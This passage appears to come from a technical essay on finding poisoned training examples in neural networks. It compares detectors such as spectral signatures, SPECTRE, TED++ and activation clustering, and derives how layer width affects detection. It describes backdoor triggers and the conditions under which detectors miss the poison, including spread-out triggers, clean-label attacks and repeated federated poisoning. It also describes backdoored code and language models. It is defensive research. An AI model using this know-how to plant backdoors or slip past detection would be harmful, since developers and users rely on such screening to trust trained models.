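| 10 (output layer) | 0.0% | 2.4% |

False alarms stayed at about 2 percent or less in all of these cases.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the bottleneck layer would sit between layers 9 and 10. The detector caught 60 to 99 percent of triggered images at layer 9, but almost none at layer 10, the output layer. A 16-unit bottleneck could give results like either layer's. It is only a little wider than the ten-score output layer, so there is a real concern that it would also detect poorly.

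The defender could instead put the bottleneck layer just after layer 8, between two blocks, where no skip connection would bypass it. But in the version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, layer 8 produces 512 activations at each of 16 grid positions, or 8,192 in all. Reducing the 512 to 16 at every position would still leave 256 activations. Reducing the whole grid to 16 numbers would destroy the spatial layout that the last block is built to process. A bottleneck layer at the better depth would therefore be much wider, or damage the classifier much more, than one at the end.

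The study is limited evidence for the proposal because it examined triggered test images, not poisoned training examples, and the network may respond differently to examples it has trained on. The detector also relied on clean reference images, 10 percent of the test set, which the defender here does not have. Against IAD, at the recommended threshold, cosine similarity caught 99 percent of triggered images, while ordinary distance caught only 53 percent. Activations that point in an unusual direction may therefore be a better sign of poison than activations far from the class average.

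### Drifting apart and rejoining

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in plots of activations from four layers of a ResNet-18 under one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. In the earliest of these layers, triggered images lay among the clean ones. They then moved away, and by the third layer most were clearly outside the clean region. In the fourth, they had rejoined the clean images.

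The plots are weak evidence because they cover a single attack and the plotting method distorts distances. The detector that Le and colleagues built gives stronger support because it uses an input's whole path through the network. If the network classifies an input as a bird, the detector sorts a few clean reference images by their distance from the input at each layer and records how far down the list the first bird appears. If the input really is a bird, another bird should appear near the top at every layer. If it is an airplane with the trigger, images of other classes may be closer to it than the birds are in the middle layers.

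An earlier detector, TED, used these ranks alone. It could fail when an image lay far from all the clean images but the nearest one was still a bird. TED++ therefore estimates how far apart clean images normally lie at each layer, and gives the worst possible rank to any input beyond that distance. It then flags inputs whose sequence of ranks does not resemble those of clean images.

With only five clean images per class, TED++ reached an average AUROC of 0.97 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.83 for TED. (AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) On the attack in the plots, TED++ scored 0.94 and TED 0.63, but TED did better on two of the nine attacks. Like Jebreel et al.'s detector, TED++ screens inputs to a finished model and needs some verified images.

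The best layer also varies when a defender screens training data. Two kinds of attack are especially hard for a detector that uses only the last hidden layer. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves every class to a different one, and in an untargeted attack, it causes wrong answers without a fixed target class. The trigger alone does not determine the label in either attack, so the backdoor may not be simpler to learn than ordinary features. Activation clustering detected an all-to-all attack on MNIST, but photographs are harder than digits, and an attacker can use much less poison.

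LoRA fine-tunes a large model by training a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) varies both the rank and the layer that receives the add-on. In the language models tested, backdoored add-ons were easier to tell from clean ones in later layers, while moderate changes in rank made little difference. The comparison with bottleneck width is loose, because rank limits the change to the weights rather than the number of activations, and the detector examined whole add-ons rather than training examples. Still, the result suggests that a bottleneck's position should be tested as well as its width, k.

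### The stage of training

Detectors usually inspect a fully trained network, but Shi and colleagues argue that poisoned examples are easiest to find early in training. A trigger that reliably predicts the target class is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real objects. As the shortcut explanation predicts, poisoned examples therefore form their own cluster before the network has learned to separate the clean ones by class.

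Cluster Segregation Concealment (CSC) trains a ResNet-18 normally for 100 epochs. After each of the first ten epochs, it takes the last hidden layer's activations for all training examples and compresses them with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbors together. It then groups them with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and does not need a preset number of clusters. CSC treats a cluster as suspicious if it is not the largest and contains examples from a single class or from every class. It collects suspicious examples over all ten epochs because results from any one early epoch are unstable.

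On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues compared its detection with activation clustering. Some of their results were:

| Attack | Activation clustering: precision / recall | CSC: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 37.2% / 80.9% | 100% / 94.9% |
| WaNet (warped image) | 24.5% / 96.5% | 98.5% / 96.4% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 5.4% / 57.4% | 100% / 94.2% |
| CL (clean-label) | 1.2% / 14.3% | 100% / 99.3% |

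The poisoned examples in the clean-label results started out in the target class, so the need to keep two classes apart cannot explain why they separated, though a learned shortcut can. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the original class contributing to the separation when the attacker changes labels and the trigger contributing more when the labels are correct.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because CSC also uses different compression and clustering methods and a different rule for flagging suspicious clusters. Measuring the benefit of looking early would require running the same detector at several epochs. The flagging rule also depends on timing. It works while most clean examples still share one large cluster. Once the network has learned to recognise trucks, a cluster of ordinary trucks would be smaller than the largest cluster and contain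 a single class, so the rule would flag it.

Shi and colleagues then give the detected examples a new, eleventh label and retrain only the output layer. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.6 to 0.02 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.7 to 94.4 percent. Since the output layer is linear, the 512 activations must still have contained a usable difference between triggered and clean images after 100 epochs. Activation clustering may fail on a trained network despite this difference because it has no labels marking which examples to separate. A defender with a narrow layer would face the same problem, with fewer activations to preserve the difference.

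Early inspection has its own weaknesses. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) examines defenses that rely on poisoned examples having unusually low loss early in training. These defenses worked badly at low poisoning rates, and they failed completely when the attacker added correctly labeled examples containing the trigger to weaken the separation. CSC looks for clusters instead of low losses, so it may be less vulnerable. But when Shi and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, they went no lower than 1 percent of the whole set, or about 500 images, twice as many as in the running example.

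### Inspecting one layer at one time

A defender who adds a bottleneck layer must choose its position before training, without knowing anything about the attack. In an ordinary network, the defender can record several layers and compare them afterwards, though even a sensible rule for choosing among them has exceptions. Jebreel and his co-authors look for the layer where clean images make their largest jump toward the class average. The widest gap between poisoned and clean examples is usually in that layer or one of the two before it, but it was outside those three layers for the WaNet attack on MobileNetV2 with traffic signs.

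Premise 1 holds at every depth, but the poison stands out only between the early and late layers. In an early layer, the grey pixel may be a minor detail among thousands of activations, and by a late layer the network may already have converted it into the answer "bird".

The choice of when to record activations is easier to fix. Saving 16 activations for each of 50,250 images after each of the first ten epochs takes about 32 megabytes (8 million numbers at four bytes each). The defender could also save the activations of layers 8 and 9 at the same points, averaged over the grid, in about 2 gigabytes. Comparing the layers could distinguish two kinds of failure. If the poison stands out in the wide layers but not in the narrow one, the bottleneck has hidden it. If it stands out in none of them, premise 2 has failed for that attack, and the width of the bottleneck is not the cause.

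## Finding poisoned examples with spectral signatures

To inspect a narrow layer, the defender needs to score how unusual each training example is. Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method gives each example a single score and works on a layer of any width. Its mathematics also shows how the width could matter.

### The direction in which a class varies most

We first subtract the average activation of all training images labelled "bird" from each image's activation. Projecting these centered activations onto a direction, represented by a vector u of length 1, gives one number per image. The average of the squares of these numbers is the variance of the class in that direction. The covariance matrix Σ gives this variance for any direction u as uᵀΣu.

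The direction with the greatest variance, v, is the top singular vector of the centered matrix of activations. The square of its singular value equals the variance along v times the number of images. A small group of images far from the rest increases the variance along the line between the two groups. If there are enough of these images and they are far enough away, v points along that line.

The algorithm has five steps:

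1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, subtract the average activations h̄ from the activations hᵢ of each image.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the class.
4. Give each image the score ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain from random weights.

In the earlier example of a layer with two units, the average clean bird has activations (3, 0.2) and the average poisoned airplane has (0.5, 4), so the two averages are 4.5 apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and 5 percent of the class is poison, the poison raises the variance along the line between the averages from 0.25 to 1.23, so v points along that line. The class average lies close to the clean birds because they make up most of the class. Poisoned airplanes therefore score about 19 on average,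 and clean birds about 0.3.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in every direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here "separate" means that some cut-off score has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. The required distance grows as poison becomes scarcer, from about 11σ when 5 percent of the class is poisoned to 24.5σ when 1 percent is.

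The reason is visible in the covariance of the mixed class:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term contributes ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along Δ and nothing perpendicular to it. When ε is 5 percent and the two averages are only as far apart as the lemma requires, this comes to 5.7σ². The variance along Δ is then so much greater than in any perpendicular direction that v must point mostly along Δ. The two averages are still at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

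The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most a fraction ε of any group lies more than σ/√ε from the group's average in a given direction. A cut-off about halfway between the groups therefore works.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so its bound is very conservative. It allows 5 percent of examples to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the average, whereas in a normal distribution fewer than one in 100,000 do. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the two-unit example, the condition requires a distance of 5.5, but the scores already separate the groups easily at a distance of 4.5.

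### Where the number of units enters

The number of units does not appear in this condition, which concerns the true averages and covariances. A defender has to estimate v from a few thousand examples, and a wide layer has more directions in which the examples could vary a lot by chance. Tran and colleagues also proved a version for this case. It requires a somewhat greater distance, |Δ|² ≥ 10σ²/ε, and assumes that no example lies extremely far from its group's average. It succeeds with a probability of at least 90 percent if the number of examples n is on the order of

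d · log n / ε

With n = 5,000, the number of clean images in a CIFAR-10 class, the expression gives:

| Width d | 5% of the class poisoned | 1% of the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 349,000 | 1,744,000 |
| 512 | 87,000 | 436,000 |
| 16 | 2,700 | 13,600 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 6,800 |

At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, 5,000 images seem to be enough for 16 units and far too few for 512. This supports premise 3 less strongly than it appears to, because the expression omits a constant factor, so only the ratios between the entries are meaningful. The condition is also sufficient rather than necessary. Spectral signatures have worked on a layer with 4,096 activations, for which the expression gives about 700,000 images.

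An idealized case suggests that width has a smaller effect. If clean activations vary equally in all directions, the largest variance measured in n examples is about (1 + √(d/n))² times the true variance, by a standard result on random matrices. With 5,000 examples, this factor is 1.1 for 16 units, 1.7 for 512 and 3.6 for 4,096. If 5 percent of the examples are poisoned and just meet the lemma's condition, they can multiply the variance along Δ by nearly 7, so the poison would stand out at all three widths.

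The layer's width does matter when the poison is weaker. By the same theory, v contains no information about the poison if the groups are less than about 2.6σ apart in a layer of 512 units, or about 1.1σ apart in a layer of 16. But when the groups are that close, they overlap so much that even the ideal direction would separate them badly.

These calculations keep Δ and σ fixed while the width changes. Training a network with a narrow layer would change both, and the lemma does not predict how.

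### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a small ResNet with eight pairs of original and target classes. They used the activations of the second-to-last residual block, where the method removed the most poison on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because it requires knowing which images are poisoned, although the method also worked on many of the other late layers. Some of their results were:

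| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Same test, clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane with grey pixel, labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Airplane with grey pixel, labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Car with brown pixel, labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car with brown pixel, labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
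| Cat with a random mark, labelled "horse" | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Tran and colleagues require a working backdoor to succeed about 90 percent of the time. With 250 images, the grey pixel fell short of that rate, while several other marks exceeded 95 percent. The method missed 57 of the 250 grey-pixel images, too few to recreate the backdoor after retraining. In this table, the backdoor that worked best was also the easiest to remove, as expected if a strong trigger produces a large Δ.

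The poison also increased the largest singular values. Adding the poisoned airplanes to the clean birds raised the top three from 1,194, 1,116 and 968 to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. For cats, the poisoned cars raised the largest from 1,017 to 1,884, roughly tripling the variance in the top direction.

These figures allow a rough check of the lemma. The poison moved the average activations of the bird class by 6.2. If there were 500 poisoned images, the averages of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 apart. (With 250, the measured shift and the singular values would be inconsistent.) The clean birds' standard deviation σ in their most variable direction was about 17, so the distance was about 4σ, compared with about 5.6σ for cats. The lemma requires 8.1σ at this poisoning rate, yet the method found nearly all the poison in both cases.

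The same calculation on raw pixels failed, even when Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger around during training. Simpler scores on the learned activations also did worse. The lengths of the activation vectors overlapped substantially between poisoned and clean examples, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate the two groups well.

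Detection can also fail when there is too much poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) retested the method on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger. The AUROC fell from 0.93 when 1 percent of the whole training set was poisoned to 0.81 at 5 percent and 0.55 at 10 percent, although the backdoor worked in over 90 percent of cases at every rate. All the poison went into one class, so these rates correspond to about 9, 33 and 50 percent of that class.

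The decline follows from the formula for the score. Along Δ, the poisoned group lies (1 − ε)|Δ| from the class average and the clean group ε|Δ|. When half the class is poison, these distances are equal, so both groups get the same scores even if v points exactly in the direction of Δ. A defender who plotted the projections without squaring them might still see two clusters.

### When ordinary variation hides the poison

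The top direction can also be the wrong one. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, trained a similar network with poisoned trucks labelled "deer". Against a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures worked with 500 poisoned images but failed with 250 or 125. Against some other triggers, they failed even with 500. The table compares them with SPECTRE, the method that Hayase and colleagues propose instead:

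| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defense | Spectral signatures: removed / success after | SPECTRE: removed / success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 / 0.4% | 500 / 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 / 88% | 249 / 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 / 83% | 122 / 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 / 97% | 486 / 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96% | 2 / 97% | 249 / 0.1% |

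With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed only clean deer images, and the backdoor worked better after retraining than before. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three pixels, and the attacker uses all three together on test images. This spreads the poison over several directions in the activations. The periodic pattern shows that a backdoor can be highly effective and almost invisible in the top direction, contrary to what the earlier results suggested.

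Hayase and colleagues attribute these failures to uneven variation among clean images. Suppose the clean birds in the two-unit example have a standard deviation of 2 in the first unit instead of 0.5, perhaps because that unit responds to the bird's size. The top direction now points almost entirely along the first unit, where the poison is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the clean average. The poison is more than seven standard deviations away in the second unit, but that unit barely affects the score.

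Whitening corrects the imbalance by rescaling the activations so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, it divides the first activation by 2 and the second by 0.5. The poisoned airplanes are then 7.7 standard deviations from the clean birds, and the direction from one group to the other is again the direction of greatest variance.

Whitening requires the average and covariance of the clean examples, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. The ordinary covariance of the whole class includes the poisoned examples, so using it would also shrink the variation they cause. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which compares the data with a normal distribution, discards points that are too extreme for it, and repeats until the fit is good enough.

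In an ablation test, Hayase and colleagues removed these parts of the method. Against the three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, their detector found none of the poisoned images without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening and 245 with robust whitening. Against the one-pixel attack with the same number of poisoned images, it found 131, 203 and 249, respectively.

Robust whitening also worked against clean-label backdoors in which the attacker distorts real images of deer so that the network relies on the trigger to classify them. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images in every test that had at least 62. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures found between 0 and 28, depending on how the attacker had distorted the images.

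In these tests, the defender knew the true number of poisoned images and used it to decide how many to remove, though Hayase and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to that choice. SPECTRE also failed for some combinations of classes. When the attacker labelled 500 airplanes as trucks and used a three-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 374 of them, and the backdoor still worked 58 percent of the time. With 125 deer labelled "automobile", it removed none. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the poisoned and clean activations had merged before the layer they examined. If so, a bottleneck layer near the output would have the same problem.

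### Scoring several directions at once

After whitening, the defender could score each example by its squared projection onto the top direction, as before, or by its squared distance from the average in all directions. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain the weaknesses of both scores in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The first can miss poison that lies in other directions, and the second can miss a group of examples all shifted slightly the same way, because no single one is unusually far from the average.

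Their quantum entropy score is a compromise between the two. SPECTRE uses the version

score(i) = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (λ_max − 1))

Here h̃ᵢ is the whitened activation vector of example i, Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data including the poison, I is the identity matrix, λ_max is the largest variance in Σ̃, and the trace, Tr(Q), is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The score is a weighted average of squared projections, in which a direction with variance λ has weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)). Directions therefore count for more when the data vary along them more than clean data should. When α is 0, the score measures total distance, and as α grows without limit, only the direction with the largest variance counts.

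SPECTRE sets α to 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with the normal variance of 1. In one test with 500 poisoned images, this setting missed none, while total distance missed 3 and the top direction alone missed 118. With 250 poisoned images and two different trigger pixels, it missed 30, while the other two methods missed 69 and 97, respectively.

Width affects how well total distance reveals poison. For normally distributed clean data in r whitened directions, the squared distance from the average has a mean of r and a standard deviation of √(2r). Poison at a distance of 7.7 adds about 59 to that mean. This is more than ten standard deviations with 16 directions but less than two with 512, where the ordinary variation of the clean examples would hide much of the poison. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for premise 3, but it assumes that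 the distance between the groups is the same in both layers.

Robust whitening should also be easier in a narrow layer. The estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the layer's width, so reducing the width from 512 to 16 divides the requirement by 1,024. When ε is 5 percent, that is still about 100,000 examples, many more than a CIFAR-10 class contains. SPECTRE works in practice with far fewer, so this guarantee also greatly overstates the number needed.

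### How many directions to keep

Hayase and colleagues get these benefits without changing the network. Their layer has 4,096 activations, and they project each class onto its r most variable directions before whitening. This is similar to making a bottleneck after training, and it lets the defender try several values of r on the same network.

No single value of r, the number of directions in the projection, worked for every attack. One clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images required r to be at most about 55. Beyond that, the projection included directions in which the clean data had too many extreme values for the robust estimator to work. A two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images required r to be at least 85, because the poison did not affect the directions in which the data varied most. That backdoor succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, so missing it would have done little harm.

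To choose r without knowing which examples are poisoned, SPECTRE tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspected examples, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the rest, and computes the average quantum entropy score. A high average suggests that it has removed the right examples, because the poison then looks extreme compared with what remains. Across the attacks they tested, the results were:

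| Number of directions | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen by SPECTRE | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible choice for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same procedure identifies the target class, since the class with the highest average score is probably the poisoned one. It identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33 percent.

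A bottleneck layer fixes the number of directions before training, so the failure of a constant r = 20 suggests that a layer of 16 units could fail too. But SPECTRE, like activation clustering, compresses each class separately, while all ten classes would share the 16 units. The trigger could affect those units either more or less strongly than it affects the top 20 directions of a wide layer.

### A proof that robust whitening can be necessary

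SPECTRE originally had experimental support but no proof that the whole method worked. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) supplied a proof in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without sending their data to the server. In this defense, the server screens the average activations each participant reports. The theorem also applies to screening individual examples.

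It assumes that clean and poisoned activations follow two normal distributions, and that after whitening the poisoned examples vary less than the clean ones in every direction. The whitened distance between the groups must then be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ measures how much the poisoned examples vary. If the poison varies very little, this requirement rises by about a quarter when the poisoned share falls from 5 to 1 percent, whereas the requirement in the lemma for spectral signatures more than doubles. The stronger result comes partly from assuming normal distributions, which have far fewer extreme values than Chebyshev's inequality allows. It also needs many more examples, on the order of d²/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

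Wang and colleagues then construct a case in which the simpler methods fail. Clean examples vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poisoned examples sit at a single point along that direction. The top direction of the combined data can then be almost perpendicular to the line between the clean and poisoned groups. After projection onto the top direction, the poisoned examples lie near the middle of the clean ones, so removing the highest-scoring examples deletes clean data and increases the poisoned share.

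Ordinary whitening doesn't help here because it uses the covariance of all the data, so the whitened data have the same variance in every direction, including the one that contains the poison. The top direction is then effectively random. In a layer of d units, the squared cosine between a random direction and the poison's direction averages 1/d, which is 0.002 for 512 units and 0.06 for 16. A narrow layer therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

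The experiments by Wang and colleagues also show that a backdoor can eventually succeed if a filter misses a little poison every time. With 3 percent of participants malicious, all existing defenses they tested, including SPECTRE, let the backdoor succeed almost every time on handwritten characters after up to 12,000 rounds of continuous training. A defender who screens a fixed dataset once and retrains from scratch is in a better position than a developer who keeps adding new data to the same model.

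### Tests on code and language models

A handful of directions is often enough in image classification, but work on code models suggests that more may be needed when few examples are poisoned. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 to summarize Python functions. The triggers were fixed pieces of unused code, unused code generated at random from a grammar, or changes adapted to each function. Without a defense, every backdoor worked 100 percent of the time, even with 1 percent of the training set poisoned.

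They then varied the number of directions, the model that supplied the activations and the share of data removed. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate after retraining was 98 percent with one to three directions and 11 percent with ten to fifty. At higher poisoning rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

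The usual settings were not the best in six of nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. For the grammar-based trigger at 5 percent, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100 percent, while the best ones reduced it to 4 percent. But Le and colleagues identified the best settings by retraining and measuring the attack success rate, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. They also found that the share of poison removed was only weakly correlated with whether the backdoor still worked after retraining, and that the share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide. A test of the narrow layer should therefore measure attack success after retraining as well as count the poisoned examples the layer finds.

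Quantum entropy scores have also helped detect unusual behavior in language models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detector had to identify the prompts with the second kind of name. The quantum entropy score had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B.

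Results varied greatly between tasks. Detection was usually easy on arithmetic, but for Llama the detectors averaged close to chance on questions about sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Johnston and colleagues also measured the ratio of the squared distance between the two groups to the total variance of the activations, which is similar to the ratio in the spectral signature lemma. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

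Their detector had an important advantage over SPECTRE, because it whitened the activations using examples already known to be normal. It also looked for anomalies in new prompts, where they were common, whereas a defender screening training data has to find a few poisoned examples among thousands. The later study *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.94 for activation-based detectors on a language model with a simple trigger, once the model had learned the backdoor well.

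## What narrowing a layer does to the difference between poisoned and clean examples

The advantages of having few dimensions depend on poisoned and clean examples remaining as far apart in a narrow layer as in a wide one. Whether they do depends partly on the architecture alone and partly on how training uses the few units available.

### What a narrower layer can add

Let g be the 512 activations of the ordinary last hidden layer and h the k activations of the bottleneck layer that follows it:

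h = Ug + a

Here U is a matrix of learned weights with k rows, and a is a vector of constants. The network computes h from g, so a defender who has g can compute h and run any test on it. The best detector that uses g is therefore at least as good as the best one that uses h. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds for any function, linear or not, and for any k.

So narrowing adds no information. A 16-unit layer can't reveal a difference that is absent from the 512 activations before it, though it might make an existing difference easier to find. (The comparison applies within one network. Adding the bottleneck layer also changes how the layers below it train, so g may differ from the activations of a network without one.)

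How much of the difference must survive depends on the detector. Take the squared distance from the clean average after whitening, for which clean scores have a standard deviation of √(2d) and poison at a distance D adds D². If the bottleneck layer keeps a share f of D², the poison stands out more than before only if

f D² / √(2k) > D² / √(2d), which means f > √(k/d)

A layer narrowed from 512 units to 16 must keep at least 18 percent of the squared distance between poisoned and clean examples for the poison to stand out as much as before. Sixteen random directions would keep only 3 percent on average. At the distance of 7.7 used earlier, the poison would stand out by only 0.3 standard deviations in those directions, compared with 1.9 in the wide layer.

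The choice of directions therefore matters more than their number, and it is also the main difference between a built-in bottleneck and reduction after training. PCA and ICA choose directions from the activations of one class, including those of any poisoned examples, so a large enough poisoned group affects the choice.

An autoencoder also compresses during training, but leaving out the grey pixel would slightly raise its loss. A classifier has to use the pixel to label the 250 airplanes as birds, but its loss doesn't require the airplanes to remain distinguishable from real birds afterwards.

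### When the outputs already contain the activations

A second derivation sets a lower limit on useful widths. Suppose the bottleneck layer feeds a linear output layer over C classes, so that z = Wh + b. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Subtracting the average over the classes from z, from b and from each column of W gives

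z̄ = W̄h + b̄

If W̄ has full column rank, every change in the activations changes at least one centered score, and the defender can solve for the activations exactly:

h = (W̄ᵀW̄)⁻¹W̄ᵀ(z̄ − b̄)

Each column of W̄ sums to zero, so at most C − 1 of its columns can be linearly independent. The formula therefore requires k ≤ C − 1, or at most nine units for CIFAR-10. The defender doesn't need the scores, because centering the log probabilities also gives z̄.

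For example, suppose a single unit feeds two classes, with a weight of 2 to "bird", a weight of −1 to "airplane" and no constants. The "bird" score then exceeds the "airplane" score by three times the activation. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 95 percent, the difference is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the activation must be 0.98.

With nine units or fewer, the layer's activations therefore contain no information beyond the ten probabilities. If a poisoned airplane image has the same probabilities as an ordinary bird image, it also has the same activations.

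A linear layer of nine units doesn't restrict what the network can compute. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the centered output weights form a 10 × 512 matrix of rank nine at most, and any such matrix is the product of a 10 × 9 matrix and a 9 × 512 matrix. The bottleneck restricts the network only if it has fewer than nine units or if its units apply a nonlinear function.

The outputs may still be enough to detect some poison. For example, a network might give a poisoned airplane a 3 percent chance of being an airplane, but give a typical bird a 3 percent chance of being a deer. However, the layer-by-layer detector of Jebreel and his co-authors, applied to the output scores of a ResNet-18, caught at most 2.4 percent of triggered images in the two attacks described earlier.

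In a layer of 16 units, seven directions do not affect the centered scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is Wᵀ(p − y), and since the entries of p − y sum to zero, it always lies in the span of the nine directions that do affect the centered scores. A difference between poisoned and clean examples along the other seven can therefore persist, although weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, may weaken it. A 512-unit layer has 503 such directions.

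A wide layer can represent many differences between examples that don't matter to the label, and narrowing the layer removes most of that capacity. This is a serious argument against premise 3, but it doesn't apply if there are nonlinear layers between the bottleneck and the output.

### Information and the number of units

Poisoned and clean birds need the same label, so training may simply merge them. The information bottleneck makes this tendency explicit by choosing a representation T of the input X that minimizes

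I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where Y is the label and β sets the importance of predicting it. The mutual information I(X;T) measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. With ten equally common classes, the label contains 3.3 bits. An ideal representation would keep those 3.3 bits and nothing else, so every image labelled "bird" would have the same activations and the poison would be invisible. Ordinary training has no term that penalizes I(X;T), so it need not reach this point.

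Reducing the number of units doesn't impose the penalty either, because even a few units can take finely graded values, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. A single unit stored as a 32-bit number could give each of 50,250 images its own value, since telling them apart takes only 15.6 bits.

To get a meaningful measurement, the experiments used networks trained with random noise added to the activations, which blurs fine variations. The noise also limits how much information each unit can transmit, so a layer's capacity depends on its width. If a unit's activations have a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in these experiments, the unit can transmit at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.16) ≈ 1.4 bits. A layer of 16 units can therefore transmit at most about 23 bits, and a layer of 512 units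 about 730. A defender could add noise to a narrow layer to limit its information, but the noise might also obscure the difference between poisoned and clean examples.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much information the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, with 512 units, kept about poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images. They compared these estimates with two-dimensional plots of the activations:

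| Attack | Information kept about poisoned images | Position in the plots |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | More than for clean images | Separate cluster, later splitting into smaller ones |
| Blend (faint overlay on the whole image) | Almost none by the end | Small, compact, separate cluster |
| WaNet (warped image) | More than for Blend | Mixed with clean images at first, then a loose cluster |
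| LC (clean-label) | Less than for clean images | Scattered at first, then merged into the target class |

They argue that the BadNets result occurs because the network represents both the patch and the original object. But the measure is a poor indicator of whether a defender could find the poison, because it reflects how much the poisoned images differ from each other, not how far they are from clean ones. For example, the network kept almost no information about individual Blend images, yet they formed a clearly separate group.

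At 512 units, the results support separation for the three attacks that change labels and merging for the clean-label attack. However, Liu and colleagues changed the labels of 10 percent of the images in every class, so about half of the target class was poison. When they reduced the rate to 1 percent of the whole set, the information about Blend and WaNet images quickly fell to almost nothing. BadNets images were harder to distinguish from clean ones in a second type of network, VGG16, than in ResNet-18.

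### Neural collapse

Work on neural collapse describes merging more precisely. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that when training continues after a network has fitted every training example, the last hidden activations of all examples with the same label converge to a single point. If the classes are equally common, these points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, and the output weights line up with them.

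A simplex with ten corners needs nine dimensions. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat narrower layers in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. Their theorem covers layers of k units when the number of classes is between k + 2 and 2k, or five to eight units for ten classes. At the optimum, every example's activations equal the output weights of its class, so examples with the same label still have identical activations. The points for any two classes are at least a right angle apart. With five units, each unit could have one class at its positive end and another at its negative end.

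For ten classes, this result and earlier ones give the following:

| Units k | Class points at the optimum | Activations recoverable from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners of a regular decagon | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | Not yet characterized | Yes |
| 5 to 8 | At least a right angle apart | Yes |
| 9 | Regular simplex | Yes |
| 10 or more | Regular simplex | Only in part |

The last column assumes that the centered output weights have full column rank.

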